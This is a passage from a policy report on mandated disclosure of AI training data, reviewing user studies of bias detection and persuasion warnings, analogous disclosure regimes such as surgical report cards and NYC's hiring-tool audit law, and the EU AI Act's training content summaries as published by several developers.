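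The researchers asked whether the system treated every racial group equally, and in all three experiments most participants reported no bias. The last experiment had equal numbers of Black and white participants. Black participants were more likely to spot the problem, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. People became suspicious mainly after seeing the system make mistakes, for example when it read white people's expressions correctly and misread Black people's. They then ignored the training data and judged the system by its output.

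Few kinds of training data are easier to interpret than photographs, so people who miss a pattern in a display of faces seem unlikely to find a political or cultural tilt in a table of web sources. However, the result for Black participants suggests that people notice more when the data portrays their own group badly. A disclosure about language or religion might therefore be read most closely by the groups it concerns.

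Information about training data can affect users' trust even when it doesn't help them find bias. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, showed 430 people another system that supposedly read emotions from faces. They told participants that more than 500 volunteers had labeled nearly 10,000 facial images, then showed them a sample of the labels. Half of the participants saw a sample with every label correct, and the other half saw one with only 50% correct. Some participants then saw the system classify four faces. In the biased version, it got both white faces right and both Black faces wrong.

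Participants who saw accurate labels found the training data much more credible. Among those who saw no output, confidence in the system's competence was 3.37 on a seven-point scale for people who found the data least credible and 5.62 for those who found it most credible. Among those who saw biased output, confidence was between 3.5 and 3.7 regardless of how credible they found the data.

Their willingness to act on the system's judgments held up better. Even after seeing it misread both Black faces, participants who had seen accurate labels were more willing to rely on it, by an estimated 1.4 to 1.8 points. Chen and Sundar acknowledge that four classifications may have been too few to change their minds. Still, good documentation made people more willing to follow a system that had just treated two groups differently, which is a reason to be cautious about attractive disclosures.

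Information about diversity may have a similar effect. Chen and Sundar cite an earlier study by Chen in which showing racial diversity in the training data or among the labelers improved people's expectations of the system. In that study, people who expected the system to be fair trusted it more, even after it gave biased results. But they also cite work by Anik and Bunt in which showing the demographics of the training data helped users identify bias. How the information is presented seems to matter, and a developer who controls the presentation has a reason to choose the version that builds trust.

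### Telling users which way a model leans

A more direct disclosure would tell users about a model's bias. That could be useful even if the model never changed, provided it made people harder to influence. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studied 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and found that models with a partisan bias influenced people of both parties, including those with opposing politics. People who knew more about AI were somewhat less affected, although Fisher and colleagues describe that link as weak.

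Models may influence people less when they haven't been told to take a side. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model arguing for a position changed people's political attitudes, but a model that only answered their questions had no detectable effect. Most research on warnings uses models instructed to persuade, so it may overstate how much protection people need from an ordinary chatbot.

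*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) came closest to testing disclosure of training data composition. Its 2,144 participants were Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others also read about political donations and statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Another group read only a general note that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT then tried to change each participant's mind over three rounds of conversation, with instructions not to invent evidence.

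Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, used a harsher general warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. They told people that someone can prompt a model to persuade or manipulate, and that the model may then present only one side. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the model would argue. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* tested a different kind of influence in two experiments with 2,582 people, who wrote about public issues while an AI assistant suggested biased ways to finish their sentences.

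| Experiment | What people learned | Change in the AI's influence |
|---|---|---|
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | AI systems may be biased despite efforts to correct this | No detectable change |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The training data leans towards the other party | 23% less |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The same, plus the politics of OpenAI's head | 28% less |
| Orchinik and Rand | Someone can prompt a model to persuade or manipulate | 46% less |
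| Orchinik and Rand | The same, plus the side this model would argue | No detectable difference from the general warning |
| *Biased AI Writing Assistants* | The assistant is biased | No detectable change |

DiGiuseppe and Robison measured influence by how far agreement with the mistaken belief fell on a scale from 0 to 4. Agreement fell by 1.20 points in the control group and by 0.93 among people who had read about the training data, so the message reduced influence by (1.20 − 0.93) / 1.20, or about 23%. This shows that a statement about composition can change how people respond to a model, even without figures.

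The longer message didn't help participants respond more accurately, though. ChatGPT was arguing for the economists' consensus, so participants who distrusted it more ended up further from that consensus. In the control group, 34% gave up their original view entirely, compared with 22% of those who read the longer message. Those who read the longer message also wrote and argued more, which suggests they were defending their side rather than losing interest.

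DiGiuseppe and Robison also chose the message according to each person's politics. Before talking to the same model, Republicans read that its training data contained a lot of material from mainstream media, universities and progressive websites, while Democrats read that it contained a lot from cable news, X and conservative websites. A large corpus contains plenty of both, so a politician or a rival company could use an accurate disclosure to discredit the same model with either party. People can also make such claims without a disclosure, as Elon Musk did in 2023 when he blamed "woke" training data for left-wing bias in AI.

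The two general warnings had very different effects, plausibly because of their wording. DiGiuseppe and Robison's note described bias as something developers try to correct and called AI systems "helpful tools". Orchinik and Rand's warning said that somebody might be trying to manipulate the reader. People seem to resist when they have reason to suspect a motive or an opposing party. They can suspect either without a detailed account of the training data, and in Orchinik and Rand's experiment even naming the model's side had no detectable additional effect.

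Warnings had no effect on the writing assistant's influence, whether people saw them before or after using it. A suggested ending to one's own sentence looks less like an argument than what a chatbot says in a debate, where a person can argue back. Scientific American reports that attitudes shifted even among participants who used none of the suggested text, and that most people did not notice the bias or the change in their own views.

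All three sets of experiments measured people's opinions shortly after they used the AI, not which model they chose next. DiGiuseppe and Robison also asked about future use, and their longer message slightly reduced people's willingness to let AI challenge their opinions again. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in trust in AI. We can't tell from either result whether users would switch to a less biased model if they could find one.

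### Who might read on users' behalf

The informed-minority hypothesis is more plausible for intermediaries than for shoppers. A company that buys a chatbot for 50,000 employees can matter more to a developer than thousands of individual subscribers, and it can pay someone to read the documentation. The software study followed retail shoppers, so its figure of one or two in 1,000 is weak evidence about such buyers.

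Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that intermediaries strengthen the case for mandates. In their view, good intermediaries mostly replace mandated disclosure and don't depend on it. Researchers who study AI can do some of their work without a mandate, but not all of it. The researchers in section 1 who scored models on a map of world values needed only access to the models. Ceron and colleagues, who measured the political content of training data, could study OLMo 3's corpus because its developers had published it. Nobody outside a company can count the languages in a corpus that the company keeps secret. A mandate would therefore give researchers more new information if it covered the composition of training data than if it covered only the model's answers.

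Researchers use this kind of information, but they don't buy models in large numbers. They affect developers mainly through other people who act on their findings, such as journalists. Journalists can also find bias without a disclosure, as the Los Angeles television station found dirty kitchens before there were grade cards. An offensive chatbot reply makes a similar story, and Chen and Sundar's work suggests that the public would find it more persuasive than a table of sources.

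Public buyers have more direct power, and one as large as the federal government can get developers' attention. President Trump's 2025 executive order on "woke AI" concerned the government's own systems, and DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a December 2025 Reuters report that AI vendors would have to measure political bias to sell to federal agencies. But the reported requirement is to measure bias, not to describe training data. The order also targeted one political direction, and another government might use its contracts to push the other way.

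Business customers can have practical reasons to care about composition, as did the hospital in Abuja that Bender and Friedman imagined. But an imagined case isn't evidence of how often companies read documentation about training data, or whether they have rejected a model because of it. A company is likely to worry first about accuracy, cost and security. A bank whose chatbot answers questions about mortgages may never see the model give advice about religion or family.

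### Switching to another model

A reader who dislikes what a disclosure reveals needs an alternative to switch to. An individual can cancel a subscription in minutes, as the "QuitGPT" campaign of early 2026 urged people to do. According to DiGiuseppe and Robison, its organizers were reacting to political donations by AI companies and their executives, which are easier to understand and be angry about than training data. Switching takes more work for a business that has built a product around a model, because it has to adapt its software and test the replacement on its own tasks.

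The larger problem is that the alternatives may have the same bias. Chilean shoppers could choose a cereal without a warning label from the same shelf, but nearly all the models in the studies from section 1, including Chinese ones, lean the same way. A customer who wants more traditional advice could read every developer's disclosure and still find few models that offer it.

Users can sometimes change their request instead of switching models, by asking for a religious view or for advice that takes their parents' wishes seriously. Chen and Sundar tested a tool that coaches people to write better requests for AI-generated images. It made participants more aware of bias and more confident that they could reduce it, according to Penn State's *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness of bias in generative AI systems*. Many also found it frustrating, and some felt scolded by the system for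 not being inclusive.

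## How do producers comply with disclosure rules without improving?

Producers can often improve a published figure without improving what the public cares about. For example, an employer can narrow its pay gap by giving men smaller raises (Section 2). Responses like this are usually legal, so stricter enforcement doesn't prevent them. Some producers take the easier route of deciding that a rule doesn't apply to them.

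### Surgeons who chose healthier patients

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Bypass surgery routes blood around a blocked heart artery. Doctors usually plan it in advance, so a surgeon can turn a patient down.

For example, suppose that 2% of a hospital's healthier patients and 10% of its sicker patients die after surgery. If it operates on 80 healthier patients and 20 sicker ones, its death rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. If it replaces 15 of the sicker patients with healthier ones, the rate falls to 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 10% = 2.4%, although the surgery is no better.

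Both states adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were. But statisticians can adjust only for what is in the records, and a surgeon who has examined the patient knows more. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, add that a few unlucky deaths could ruin a surgeon's reputation, while a run of good luck would improve it much less. A cautious surgeon might therefore avoid difficult cases even if the adjustment were right on average. In an earlier survey they cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

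Early studies found that fewer New York patients were dying after bypass surgery and credited the report cards, but they looked only at people who had the operation. Dranove and colleagues also followed about 1.77 million elderly Americans who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little control over which of these patients they admit. The researchers compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states.

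After the report cards, bypass patients in the two states were 3.7 to 5.3% less ill before surgery, relative to the trend elsewhere, as measured by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year. Heart attack patients did not become less ill, so the change came from which patients were chosen for surgery rather than from a healthier population. More heart attack patients had bypass surgery than before, but the whole increase was among the healthier ones. Sicker patients also had fewer angioplasties, an alternative treatment that widens the artery from inside.

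The sicker patients did worse as a result. Their rate of returning to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, against an average of 9.4%, and their rate of repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, against an average of 5.5%. It is less clear whether more of them died, because that depends on when the New York report cards are assumed to have taken effect. The healthier patients benefited slightly, and hospital spending went up.

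When Dranove and colleagues looked only at bypass patients, as the early studies had, the one-year death rate seemed to fall by about one percentage point, so the policy would have looked successful to anyone judging it by the report cards.

One benefit of the report cards was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals. The data cover at most the first four years, and hospitals may have invested in better care later. Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting results for everyone with an illness rather than everyone who had a particular operation, because hospitals have less control over who falls ill.

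Developers who had to publish the languages in their training data could also change what gets counted. They would most likely use machine translation, although this is a prediction, since no such rule has yet been tested. A developer could cheaply translate American web pages into Hindi and report a higher share of Hindi, but the model would still learn American opinions about marriage and work from the translated text. A rule that counted only text first written in Hindi would be harder to exploit, but even an honest developer might struggle to follow it because some of the Hindi already on the web is machine-translated.

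### Nursing homes that improved what was reported

In 2002 the US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, began publishing figures on the health of residents in each nursing home, such as the percentage who needed help with daily activities. It started with six states in April and covered the whole country by November. The agency published ten measures, while government inspectors checked roughly 190 aspects of each home.

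*Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found that nursing homes' scores improved on the reported aspects of quality and got worse on the unreported ones. There was no evidence that the homes had cut staff or other resources. More likely, they moved effort from the unreported aspects to the reported ones.

*How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, a companion paper by Lu, compares inspections in the six pilot states with inspections elsewhere, using 5,434 homes inspected between January and September 2002. The share of residents with bladder or bowel problems, one of the published measures, fell by about one percentage point, or 22% of its average. But inspectors found 1.2 more violations per visit. The additional violations concerned residents' quality of life and administration, which the published measures largely did not cover.

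Economists call this a multitasking problem, after work by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom in 1991. Lu describes a home's quality as a weighted sum,

Q = a₁q₁ + a₂q₂ + … + aₙqₙ,

where each q is the quality of one aspect of care and each a is how much customers value it. Publishing every aspect would leave the relative weights as they were. Publishing only some makes those count for more in customers' choices, so a manager with a fixed number of nursing hours gains by moving some of them to the published aspects. The neglect is less severe where the same work improves both. That may be why unreported aspects of medical care, which are closely related to the published measures, hardly changed.

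Nonprofit homes behaved no differently from for-profit ones. Some economists had expected nonprofits to protect aspects of care that customers can't easily see, because their owners can't keep the money saved by cutting them. An AI developer's stated commitment to serving everyone may likewise be a weak safeguard.

Lu points out that shifting effort to the published aspects of quality could help residents if those aspects matter most to their health. How much homes responded at all is also in some doubt. *Does Information Matter?* used data from 1999 to 2005 and found that the program was generally unrelated to quality or customer demand, although homes with more competition improved more. The figures in Lu's companion paper cover only the program's first months. The evidence that nursing homes neglected unreported work is therefore weaker than the evidence that surgeons avoided sick patients.

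If a rule required AI developers to report the shares of 20 major languages in their training data, they might collect more text in those languages and put less effort into others. A rule that covered only pre-training could also lead them to spend less money and attention on choosing annotators. These are both predictions, and the second effect would be more damaging if annotators influence a model's values more than the corpus does.

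### Employers who decided the rule didn't apply

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is the closest of these cases to AI disclosure. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tools for racial and gender bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the tools.

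The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply while publishing a ratio well below 0.8.

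Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, sent 155 students to look for these disclosures a few months after the law took effect. The students searched as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Even among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, only 14 had published an audit.

The study could not establish that nearly everyone was breaking the law, because employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their tools. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can use identical software and have different obligations, and an outsider can't tell whether either has judged correctly.

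An employer with no published audit may have no such tool, not know about the law, have decided that its tool is exempt, or still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted the audit where nobody can find it, sent the required notice by email, or received a bad result and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

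This uncertainty also prevents the unraveling described in section 2. Most employers that post no audit may have nothing to disclose, so an applicant who finds no audit has no reason to assume the employer is hiding bad results.

Employers with bad audit results have a financial reason not to publish them. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The published audits therefore probably give too favorable a picture. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, although people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall short.

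*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found less favorable results in a larger collection of 116 audits published by November 2024, 53% of which contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier result because one audit can contain many ratios. Many of the audits were hard to interpret even when employers had followed the rules. The law lets employers combine their data with other employers' data, so an audit may reveal little about how the company that posted it uses the tool. It also allows test data when there is too little real data, and one audit used randomly generated applicant scores. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that employers can leave out some historical data, such as particular time periods, if they disclose the choice.

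The most common problem was missing information about some applicants' race or sex, which affected 83% of the audits. If *s* of a group's *a* known applicants were selected, and the background of another *x* applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from *s* / (*a* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*). In the earlier example, 20 applicants of unknown sex would put the women's rate between 40/120 and 60/120. If the men's rate stays at 0.5, the women's impact ratio could be anything from 0.67 to 1.

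Gerchick and colleagues applied this calculation to the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. This worst case assumes that all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Even so, many problems could go undetected in these audits.

The city did little to resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement of the law. City officials had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached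 the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that the law led some employers to stop using the tools altogether, and one employer in Wright's survey used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. This may protect applicants from a biased tool, but it does not make the tool less biased, and nobody has to publish comparable figures for the human recruiters who replace it.

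A composition rule would give AI developers similar opportunities, especially if they could decide which text has an identifiable origin. Many might label much of their corpus "unknown". If a developer attributed 2% of its text to Africa and labeled 40% as unknown, the true African share could be from 2% to 42%. Some developers already answer questions about their data vaguely (see section 5), and a rule that accepted "unknown" would let them remain vague while reporting precise-looking percentages.

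### Honest reports that don't address the harm

A company can also report honestly without fixing the problem. Section 1502 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act was meant to reduce the money that armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo made from mining. It requires companies listed in the United States to investigate whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products came from Congo or its neighbors, and to report what they find.

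Companies filed the first reports in 2014. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated that 67% of them could not determine whether their minerals came from the region. None could determine whether the minerals had financed armed groups. Most had made inquiries, but a manufacturer may be many steps removed from the mine, and smelters mix metal from different sources.

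Better tracing would not necessarily have reduced the violence. A company can make its report look cleaner by buying from another part of the world, which takes income away from Congolese miners as well as from armed groups. In *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (2017), Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim studied the American law together with a temporary Congolese mining ban and found that armed groups became more likely to loot and attack civilians. Groups that had lived off taxing the mines may have turned to looting because they lost that income. The law's effect is hard to separate from the ban's, but in 2024 the GAO also concluded that the disclosure rule had not reduced violence in eastern Congo, and found that the rule was associated with a spread of violence around small mines producing gold, which is easier to smuggle than the other three minerals.

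An accurate table of languages and regions could be irrelevant in the same way. If a model's values come mostly from post-training, or from opinions that the table doesn't record, a developer could publish every figure correctly without changing the model's advice. Developers could also respond as the companies that stopped buying from Congo did. A developer worried about reporting poorly documented text might remove it, and much of that text could come from the regions the rule was supposed to help. Both are predictions, and the first depends on evidence about training that sections 8 and 9 examine.

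### Can a weak first rule be tightened?

Supporters of disclosure can reply that a weak rule is a start, because it gets producers used to reporting and regulators can fix the gaps once they see how producers exploit them. For example, in 2008, six years after the first published measures of nursing homes, the federal government began rating each home from one to five stars. The rating relies heavily on violations found by inspectors, as Lu (2023) explained to a Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Susan Feng Lu*, so it covered much of what the 2002 measures had left out. Research that Lu cites found that one-star homes lost customers and five-star homes gained them, and that the ratings encouraged homes in competitive markets to improve.

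The homes then adapted to the new system. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* reports that they made large changes for inspections, nearly all of which disappeared as soon as the inspection was over. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) found that inspections, though unannounced, followed a predictable schedule. Homes made less effort just after an inspection and more as the next approached, and patients' chances of survival followed the same pattern. In their model, making the timing unpredictable increased effort as much as inspecting 10% more often. So regulators can improve a weak rule, but they have to keep improving it.

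New York City may be starting to tighten its enforcement. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including closer reviews of published audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to study why it received so few. City officials said that resources were limited and that there was no evidence of widespread violations. Timko and Schmidt expect more consistent enforcement if the city keeps its promises, though they write for a consultancy that sells these audits and would benefit from stronger enforcement.

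State inspectors were already visiting nursing homes and recording problems that the published measures missed, which gave the federal government an advantage over New York City. City officials had no independent source of information and could not tell which of the employers that disclosed nothing were breaking the law. A regulator that had only AI developers' own summaries would be in a similar position. A first rule on training data is more likely to improve over time if it gives the regulator access to samples of the data, even if the public sees only a summary.

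## What does the EU require about training data, and what have developers published?

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The rule has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. Free and open-source models are not exempt. The EU can fine a developer that breaks the rule up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

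Developers must fill in a standard form from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form and 34 paragraphs of guidance. A standard format makes disclosures easier to compare, as discussed in section 2, but most of the answers on this form are free text, so one developer may give a percentage where another describes the amount in words.

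### What the summaries are for

Lawmakers were thinking mainly of copyright. The Act's preamble gives copyright holders as its example of who should be able to use a summary to enforce their rights. The notice adds other purposes, such as privacy and research, and one that comes close to value bias. In paragraph 10, the European Commission suggests that companies building products on a model could use the summary to "assess the diversity of the data" and then take steps to prevent discrimination and respect linguistic and cultural diversity.

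The Commission seems to have in mind readers like the Nigerian hospital that Bender and Friedman imagined. The hospital's staff might learn from a summary that a model was trained on little Nigerian English, then add their own data or choose another model. Nothing in paragraph 10 depends on the original developer changing anything, so even if the summaries worked as the Commission hopes, they could improve some products while leaving the underlying model as biased as before.

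In paragraph 22, the Commission says that the form does not require "the exact mix and composition of data sources". The Commission wanted to protect trade secrets, including how developers curate their data. But nobody can judge how diverse a corpus is without knowing at least roughly what share comes from each source. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) uses the term "specification gap" for a mismatch between what a rule is supposed to achieve and what it makes people disclose.

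Open Future, a European policy group, had drafted a blueprint for the Commission's form that required precise figures for the size and composition of datasets. The Commission adopted much of the blueprint's structure but replaced the figures with broad ranges, according to Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*.

### What the form asks

The form covers every stage of training, including post-training. A rule limited to pre-training would give developers a reason to neglect the other stages, and in principle the form avoids this.

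Developers report the amount of text by ticking one of three ranges: less than 1 billion tokens (words or word fragments), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. A corpus at the top of the middle range is 10,000 times as large as one at the bottom. If a developer in that range reported that 1% of its text was in Hindi, the amount of Hindi could be from 10 million to 100 billion tokens.

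Developers are asked to describe the languages in their training data, with a particular focus on the EU's official languages, but not to give each language's share. A developer could therefore describe its Danish and Maltese text carefully and barely mention Hindi or Swahili.

Developers have to describe the national, regional or demographic characteristics of the whole corpus only where the information is "readily available" and describing it is relevant and practicable, so a developer that has never measured these characteristics is excused. Section 1 suggested that disclosure might reduce bias by making developers examine their own data, but this wording gives them little reason to start.

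The rules also require more detail about large sources than small ones. Developers must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same kind, such as text or images, that they used. A developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text would have to name only datasets of more than 300 billion tokens. A collection of text in Yoruba or Quechua would almost certainly fall below that limit, so the developer could describe it in general terms without naming it. For data licensed from copyright holders, developers must state only whether they have any and whether it is text, images, audio or video.

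The form's most promising question for studying bias is about web pages that the developer collected with its own crawler, a program that visits websites and copies them. The developer must describe the content, including its "geographical, linguistic or demographic characteristics", even if this information is hard to obtain. It must also list the largest 10% of the web domains it used, measured by the amount of content. Smaller companies can list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A researcher could use the list to count sites by country or identify newspapers with known politics. However, developers don't have to report how much text came from each site, and the list leaves out ready-made collections of web pages.

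A developer that used synthetic data must name any models on the market that produced it, but does not have to say how much data they produced. This section also covers AI feedback.

Human-labelled data comes under section 2.6 of the form, "Other sources of data", along with material such as books that the developer scanned itself. Developers are asked for a narrative description, but the form has no question about how many annotators there were, where they lived, what languages they spoke or what instructions they followed. In 2018, Bender and Friedman had proposed recording annotators' backgrounds, so a model for such questions was already available.

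### Four summaries compared

Two summaries from leading American companies and two from smaller European projects show how differently developers answer. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates from September and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) from July. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Apertus 1.5, a model whose developers publish its training data. The *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) from SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation, covers Bielik v3, a model designed mainly for Polish.

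| Question | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Swiss National AI Institute, Apertus 1.5 | SpeakLeash, Bielik v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens |
| Languages | "Strong English coverage" and "substantial" coverage of EU and other languages | A diverse range, with seven languages as examples | More than 1,000, in proportion to their presence on the web | Polish and English make up about 90% together |
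| Regions or demographic groups | Aims for broad geographic coverage | Row missing from the form | No regional description | Focus on Polish and European sources, including Silesian and Kashubian Wikipedia |
| Websites crawled | Types of site only | Types of site only | Used crawlers, no details | Types of site only |
| Models that made synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed others | None named | None named | DeepSeek v3 and an earlier Bielik |
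| Human-labelled data (section 2.6) | Data from the company, its vendors and "experienced professionals" | Mentions only physical texts | "No" other sources | "No" other sources |
| Can a reader work out the share of each language? | No | No | Not from the summary, but the main datasets are public | Only the combined share of Polish and English |

None of these four summaries gives the percentage of text in a given language, like the 1% for Hindi that an Indian ministry reacts to in section 1's example. OpenAI's description would fit a corpus that was 50% English or 95% English. Anthropic gives Basque, Breton and Korean as examples of languages with less text. Korean has tens of millions of speakers and Breton well under a million, so the examples give little idea of how much text either language has.

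The Swiss institute explains that the amount of text in each of Apertus's 1,000 languages reflects how common that language is on the web. The corpus therefore reproduces the web's imbalances, and the number of languages is not strong evidence of diversity. swiss.tech's *Switzerland launches its first open and transparent AI model* reports that the first version of Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 40% of them not in English. That leaves 6 trillion tokens for all the other languages, and the largest few probably account for most of them.

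Researchers can still learn far more about Apertus than about the two American models, because its summary names and links to its main datasets. They could download the data and measure how much of it is in Hindi, just as Ceron and colleagues analyzed the political content of another openly published corpus. The EU rule requires developers to identify large public datasets, but not to release data that isn't already public.

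SpeakLeash is the only one of the four to give a figure for language shares, but the 90% doesn't show how much of the corpus is Polish, which could be 20% or 80%. SpeakLeash also built Bielik on Mistral 7B, an older model from the French company Mistral. AI Accountability Lab's *Bielik v3 11B Instruct* (2026) classifies Bielik as a fine-tuned model rather than a new one, and a developer that modifies someone else's model has to describe only the data it used for the modification. The 90% therefore probably excludes the text that Mistral used, which may have shaped the model's values before SpeakLeash added any Polish text.

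The answers about regions are weaker still. OpenAI describes what its corpus "aims to provide" rather than what it contains. Anthropic's document omits the row about regional and demographic characteristics. Both companies may be relying on the exception for information that isn't readily available, but neither says so, and readers can't tell whether the companies never collected the figures or kept them private.

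The summaries contain almost nothing about annotators, who may influence a model's values more than the corpus does (see section 9). OpenAI reports that it worked with professionals to create examples of office work, but it doesn't describe who rated the model's answers or which countries those raters came from. Anthropic lists "preference data", which comes from comparing possible answers, among the types of text it used, but it doesn't explain in the relevant sections whether people or AI models made the comparisons.

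Even a "no" under section 2.6 is hard to interpret. If Apertus or Bielik learned from a public dataset of human ratings, that dataset would belong in the section on public datasets. The "no" means only that the developer had no further sources to report, so annotators may still have influenced the model.

In its answer about synthetic data, OpenAI says it already uses AI models to generate additional data in areas where training data is scarce, including some languages. This is relevant to the worry in section 4 that developers would use synthetic text to raise a language's reported share. A future rule on language shares would have to specify whether such text counts.

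OpenAI also applies its answers to all later releases in GPT-6 Astra's lifecycle. Developers who continue training a model must update its summary every six months, or sooner if the data changes significantly. But a small amount of new post-training data could noticeably change a model's advice while a description as broad as "human-generated text" stayed the same.

### The missing lists of websites

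None of the four developers names the websites it crawled. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, checked all the summaries it could find in early August, and no provider had identified the specific sites it crawled (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

In its form, the Commission asks developers for the top 10% of domain names and suggests providing them as a downloadable file. In its *General FAQ*, it also tells copyright holders that they will receive this list. An answer such as "math sites" or "region-specific portals" is therefore hard to defend. Developers can still point to some ambiguous wording in the Commission's notice, which describes the list as a summary "in a summarised narrative form" and so could suggest that describing the types of site is enough.

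Most providers also report using Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without saying which version. The archive changes over time, so researchers can't find out which pages were available to the provider. If they knew the version, they could measure its mix of languages, but they still wouldn't know which pages the provider kept after filtering.

Filtering can change a corpus's composition without adding new sources. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that a dataset's contents reveal little about why a developer included them or how anyone could contest the choice. Orr cites research showing that crawlers' page selection can favor older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. A complete list of domains would show that such sites were common, but not whether a developer chose them deliberately or used a crawler that found them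 first. Orr also finds early disclosures under California's law vague.

The contents of the training data matter more than the reasons for them when predicting a model's value bias, but the reasons become more important to someone who wants the model changed. A developer that filtered out African news sites by mistake can correct the filter, while one that never found enough of them has to look for new sources.

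### From voluntary disclosure to 80 summaries

Developers disclosed little about training data before the EU began to enforce the rule. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they reveal about their models. Orr reports that in the December 2025 index, the composition of training data was still among the most opaque subjects, particularly how companies acquired the data and what characteristics it had. The index is a useful baseline for voluntary disclosure, although the EU rule already applied to new models by then and companies knew enforcement was coming.

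Some companies had published a paragraph about training data instead of completing the form. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* gives the example of Google's documentation for Gemini 3 Pro, which listed broad categories such as synthetic data. As of March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published a summary using the form, according to the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*.

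The AI Accountability Lab has tracked the summaries since then. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search ending on January 12 found only five. By August 7, five days after enforcement began, the lab had found 39. By December the count had reached 80, according to the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*.

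The threat of enforcement probably explains much of the increase. OpenAI, Google and xAI have now published summaries, and Google has completed the form for Gemini 3 Pro. In August the lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance have since published summaries too. Some of the increase comes from older models, though. Microsoft published 12 of the 16 summaries that the lab had yet to grade in December, and several of these cover models such as Phi-1.

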